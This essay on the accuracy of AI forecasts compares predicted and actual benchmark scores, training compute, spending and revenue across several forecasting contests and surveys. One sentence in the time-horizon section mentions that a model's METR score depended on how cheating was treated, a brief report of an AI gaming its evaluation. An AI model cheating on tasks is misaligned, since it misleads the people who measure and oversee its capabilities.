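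GPT-5 was an extreme case of a wider pattern in which models improved with little extra training compute. Epoch AI estimates that in the two and a half years after GPT-4, most of the leading models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3, used less than three times its training compute, although the largest training runs were growing about fivefold a year. By the same formula, with k at 0.168, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's lead over GPT-4 on the stitched scale corresponds to about 40 times as much effective compute, and o3's to about 225 times. Extra training compute accounts for at most a factor of three in each case. The remaining factors, at least 13 and 75, came from better data, better methods and longer thinking, which a count of FLOP would not show.

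## How forecasts of benchmark scores and of compute turned out

Many published forecasts of benchmark scores and of compute can now be checked against the outcomes, which offers a way to test whether compute is easier to predict. A quantity is forecastable if predictions of it come close to the outcome, and informative if knowing its future value would help someone predict what AI will be able to do.

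A smooth trend can be easy to forecast but uninformative. The largest training runs kept growing steadily after GPT-4, but little of the improvement in most leading models over the next two and a half years came from extra training compute. Someone who had known in advance how much compute those models used would have expected them to be much weaker.

### Steinhardt's contest

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a Berkeley professor whose group had created the MATH benchmark, launched a contest on the forecasting platform Hypermind. Professional forecasters predicted the record score on four benchmarks at the end of June in each of the next four years, with a prize pool of $5,000 per benchmark. Steinhardt (2022), in *AI Forecasting One Year In*, compared the first forecasts with the results:

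| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU (academic exams) | 57.1% | about 68% |
| Something Something v2 (video) | 73.0% | somewhat higher |
| Adversarial CIFAR-10 (images altered to fool a model) | 70.4% | somewhat lower |

The forecasters gave probability distributions, and the MATH and MMLU results both fell in the far tails. For MATH, they had not expected scores to pass 50% until 2025. Even that forecast had surprised Steinhardt in 2021, when the best model scored 6.9%.

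Minerva, a Google model, set the MATH record on the day the question resolved. The previous record was about 7%, so the forecast of 12.7% would have been too high if the contest had closed a day earlier.

Steinhardt then registered his own forecasts for June 2023. He reported in *AI Forecasting Two Years In* (2023) that the MATH record had reached 69.6%, at the 41st percentile of his distribution, and that the MMLU record was at the 66th percentile. The crowd on Metaculus, another forecasting site, did slightly better than him. Hypermind's forecasters had an extra month of information and got MATH roughly right, but missed MMLU badly again. In July 2022 their median MMLU forecast for the following June was 72.5%, although Steinhardt estimated that combining the strengths of two existing models would already give 74.2%.

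The 2023 outcome also depended on the contest's rules. The researchers who set the MATH record had another method that gained about 10 points more, but it used data that the rules excluded. Soon afterwards, GPT-4 reached 84.3% with a code interpreter. That score would not have counted either, because the contest assumed no calculator. Forecasters therefore had to predict which methods would qualify as well as how good models would be.

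### The tournament of 2022

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve forecasts, recruited 80 superforecasters (generalists with strong track records) and 89 experts on subjects related to existential risk. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the first 38 of the 172 questions to resolve. These are the probabilities that each group had given to the AI results that occurred:

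| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The experts did not miss badly on the three benchmarks. An outcome with a 25% chance should happen a quarter of the time, and the three results were not independent surprises, because the same general progress in language models raised all three scores. The superforecasters did worse, giving the four outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, compared with the experts' 24.6%.

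Timing also mattered in this tournament. According to Steinhardt, the superforecasters' early forecasts gave only a 5% chance of a score on MATH in 2024 above 55%, although Minerva passed 50% at about the time those forecasts were due. He thought some of the experts had simply heard about Minerva in time.

The tournament's question about large training runs asked for dollars instead of FLOP: how much would be spent on compute in the largest AI experiment by the end of 2024, 2030 and 2050? The superforecasters' median for 2024 was $35 million. Hadshar, in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, found that Epoch AI's estimate for the most expensive run had already passed that figure by 2023. (Only about 30 superforecasters answered the questions on compute.)

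The participants' median forecasts also implied that spending would double only every 8.4 years after 2024, reaching about $300 million in 2050. Cotra's conservative forecast had spending reach that level in 2025. Many participants had estimated the current cost and applied a modest multiplier. On a related question about chip prices, some used outdated data and unknowingly predicted that computing would cost more in the future than it already did.

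The spending forecasts may have been wrong partly because forecasters misjudged how much companies were already spending. *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* points out that when forecasting ended in October 2022, outsiders did not know how much OpenAI was spending on GPT-4. But secrecy can't explain the low growth rate that forecasters predicted. Epoch AI had extrapolated past spending to get a much faster rate, and the tournament's 90% interval did not overlap Epoch AI's 80% interval.

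Cotra had erred in the opposite direction, forecasting that the most expensive training run of 2025 would cost $1 billion. *Who's right about inputs to the biological anchors model* judged her forecast "a bit too aggressive" and the tournament's "much too conservative". Her forecast for the end of 2020 was $20 million, whereas GPT-3 cost about $4.6 million. But she included unreleased models, which she thought might cost two to eight times as much, so the real error could have been small.

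These disagreements greatly affect long-range forecasts. When Hadshar put the superforecasters' medians for spending, chip prices and algorithms into Cotra's biological anchors model, the median date for transformative AI moved from 2050 to about 2090, with spending growth making the largest difference. The superforecasters themselves expected transformative AI even later. Even people who accept compute as the right variable can disagree by decades about the date, because they have to forecast compute first.

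### One-year forecasts for 2025

A survey by the AI Digest asked 421 people to forecast the end of 2025. Most were fairly junior AI professionals, and half expected machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* gives the results. The starting values here include o3, whose scores OpenAI announced while the survey was being prepared or had just opened:

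| Measure | Start | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research tasks; human experts = 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (computer security) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

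The median forecasts for RE-Bench and FrontierMath were almost exact, so people can sometimes forecast benchmark scores well, at least a year ahead. The forecasters did worst on Cybench, partly because some ignored the existing trend and others expected developers to withhold high scores on a security test.

### The expert panel of 2025 and 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute surveys a standing panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. In late 2025 it asked the panel about LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems. The median expert expected a record score of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030, according to the institute's report *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. Soon after the survey closed, GPT-5.2 scored 33%.

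A lucky run could account for some of this apparent five-year error, especially because the question counts the highest score on any edition of the test. A reader of the institute's post pointed out that 33% meant 5 problems out of 15. The leading models had previously solved one each. With so few problems, the standard error of a 33% score is about 12 points, and each problem is worth 6.7 points, or about 1.4 years of the progress that the median expert expected.

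In April and May 2026 the panel forecast the longest 80% time horizon any model would reach by the end of the year. A model's 80% time horizon is the length of software task it completes four times out of five. The record when the survey opened was 1.5 hours. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median forecasts were 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a time horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

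The forecast period runs to the end of December 2026, so the size of the error is not yet known. An increase from 3.1 hours to the experts' median of 3.4 is only 0.13 of a doubling. METR has measured doubling times of 89 days since 2024 and about 207 days over the longer period, so that increase would take two to four weeks. At either rate, models would reach the median about half a year early. The final figure may also depend on scoring decisions, as it later did for GPT-5.6 Sol, whose 50% horizon depended heavily on how METR treated cheating.

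The panel's longer forecasts imply a sharp slowdown. The median expert put 80% success on eight-hour tasks in 2030, and the median superforecaster in 2028. From Mythos's level, METR's doubling times would give a date between September 2026 and early 2027. To go from the experts' 3.4 hours at the end of 2026 to eight hours in 2030, horizons would have to double only about once every three years. (Medians from separate questions need not describe any one person's view.)

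### How far off in years

Forecast errors in percentage points can't be compared directly with errors in multiples of compute, because scores stop at 100% and compute has no such limit. It is fairer to compare how early or late each forecast level was reached. For Cybench, OSWorld and revenue, the dates below assume steady progress through 2025, with revenue starting from Epoch AI's later figure of $6.4 billion.

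| Forecast | Level and date predicted | Reached | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, Hypermind (2021) | just over 50%, mid-2025 | June 2022 | 3 years early |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, expert panel (2025) | 33%, end of 2030 | about the start of 2026 | 5 years early |
| Cybench, AI Digest survey | 62%, end of 2025 | about July 2025 | 5 months early |
| OSWorld, AI Digest survey | 60%, end of 2025 | about September 2025 | 3 months early |
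| Revenue, AI Digest survey | $16 billion, end of 2025 | about August 2025 | 5 months early |
| Costliest training run, superforecasters (2022) | $35 million, end of 2024 | 2023 or earlier | at least 1 year early |
| Largest training run, OpenAI's 2018 trend extended from AlphaGo Zero (October 2017) | 5 × 10^26 FLOP, early 2021 | mid-2025 | more than 4 years late |

By this measure, compute was not clearly easier to forecast than benchmark scores. Superforecasters underestimated both spending and scores, and the most famous compute trend was off by more than four years, compared with three years for the MATH forecast. Nobody at OpenAI had promised that the trend would continue, so that row tests an extrapolation rather than a considered forecast. The spending row tests forecasts of training compute only indirectly, because the amount of computing a dollar buys changes from year to year.

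Measuring errors in years also has a drawback. If forecasters expect a nearly flat curve, a small error in the score becomes a large error in time, which makes the LiveCodeBench Pro row look especially bad. The table also mixes forecasts made one year ahead with forecasts made four or five years ahead, and it leaves out MMLU and the Olympiad because the published summaries don't give the dates needed for the calculation. These seven cases can't show whether benchmark scores or compute are easier to forecast in general, but they do count against the assumption that compute must be easier.

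### Why forecasters missed the benchmark scores

Hypermind's interface limited how wide a distribution forecasters could enter, which may explain some of their errors. Eli Lifland, who took part, thought there was a 40% chance that this limit was why the MMLU result fell outside his 90% interval. But he was 90% sure that the MATH result would have been above his 95th percentile even without the limit. Steinhardt had also paid the forecasting group Samotsvety about $2,500 for a forecast of MATH in 2026, with no limit on the distribution. The 2022 result was already at about the 75th percentile of that forecast.

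Steinhardt believed that most machine-learning researchers would have done even worse. He had no recorded forecasts to prove it, but at least one person had told his group that MATH was pointless because it was so far beyond what models could do. Poor forecasting is a better explanation for Hypermind's second MMLU miss, since Metaculus and Steinhardt did well on the same question with less information.

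New methods explain more of the MATH result. A commenter on Steinhardt's post recalled that the published scores in 2021 came from GPT-2 and GPT-3 without chain-of-thought prompting (having a model write out its steps) or self-consistency (having it answer several times and taking the most common answer). Minerva was also trained on 26 billion tokens of text relevant to mathematics.

A forecast can still be accurate when progress comes from unforeseen methods. In his forecast for 2023, Steinhardt listed general ways models might improve. He overlooked larger training sets and did not foresee the gain from training a model to write solutions step by step. His MATH forecast was still close because he had allowed for several improvements without having to predict which would happen.

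Ability on the kind of problem in MATH seems to have improved unusually fast in the year that new methods arrived, even after a rough correction for the floor of the test. The floor may have made the jump in scores look more abrupt than the underlying progress was. On the S-shaped curve with a slope of 1, the rise from 6.9% to 50.3% corresponds to 2.6 steps of ability. The forecast rise to 12.7% corresponds to only 0.7 steps, and the following year's actual rise to 69.6% corresponds to 0.8.

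The largest misses seem to have come when new methods arrived while scores on a test were still near the floor. The score on MATH was 6.9% when the contest opened, and the best models could each solve one problem in 15 on LiveCodeBench Pro. When scores are this low, forecasters get almost no warning that a new method is starting to work. They came much closer in the AI Digest survey, where scores on all five benchmarks had already risen above the floor.

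MMLU doesn't fit this pattern, since forecasters already expected a score far above guessing. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of the floor, because the AI Digest survey looked only one year ahead and attracted people who followed AI closely. Only two large misses occurred near a floor, one of them on a 15-problem test, and nearly all the forecasts come from five years of unusually rapid progress. The evidence favours the combined explanation over poor forecasting alone, but there is too little of it to estimate how often such jumps will happen.

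### What an accurate forecast was worth

The AI Digest participants predicted the RE-Bench score almost perfectly, but Epoch AI warns that the benchmark's tasks are clean and give quick feedback, unlike AI research on millions of lines of code. So a score above that of human experts doesn't mean that AI can take over such research. The forecast for FrontierMath was also nearly exact, but it was for an edition whose faulty problems Epoch AI repaired or removed only in 2026.

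The missed forecast for SWE-bench Verified could also reflect the quality of the test as much as the speed of progress. The forecast of 88% was too high, which Epoch AI found slightly puzzling because it thought errors affected only 5% to 10% of the problems. OpenAI's later audit found faults in at least 16%. Models had together solved 87% of the problems at least once, so the faults did not strictly cap scores, but they may have lowered any single model's score.

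Accurate forecasts of scores also did little to settle forecasters' disagreements. In the AI Digest survey, people who expected AI to surpass human workers by 2030 predicted higher scores than the rest, yet the two groups were about equally accurate. Epoch AI gives the example of Lifland and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the company Mechanize, who could both predict every score correctly and still differ by decades on when general AI will arrive. Lifland expects it much sooner, largely because he and Erdil disagree about how much benchmark progress means.

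The Forecasting Research Institute found something similar in its tournament, where accuracy on short-term questions was almost uncorrelated with views on long-term risk. In its 2026 panel, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists would agree by 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists. If that happens, the median date was 2050, with the middle half of the probability between 2039 and 2065. To qualify, AI would have to outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. A forecaster's record of predicting scores on MATH or LiveCodeBench Pro can't show whether their date for reaching that standard is right.

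Revenue is closer than benchmark scores to what many forecasters want to know, although it measures payments, not benefits. Revenue forecasts were off by a factor of two, which Epoch AI called the survey's most striking result and contrasted with the good benchmark forecasts. Measured in time, however, the revenue error was about five months, the same as for Cybench. The survey had also given participants an outdated starting figure. Forecasters interested in economic effects may lose little accuracy by predicting revenue directly, but the participants had only a short revenue history to extrapolate. Epoch AI therefore recommends collecting more data on real-world indicators.
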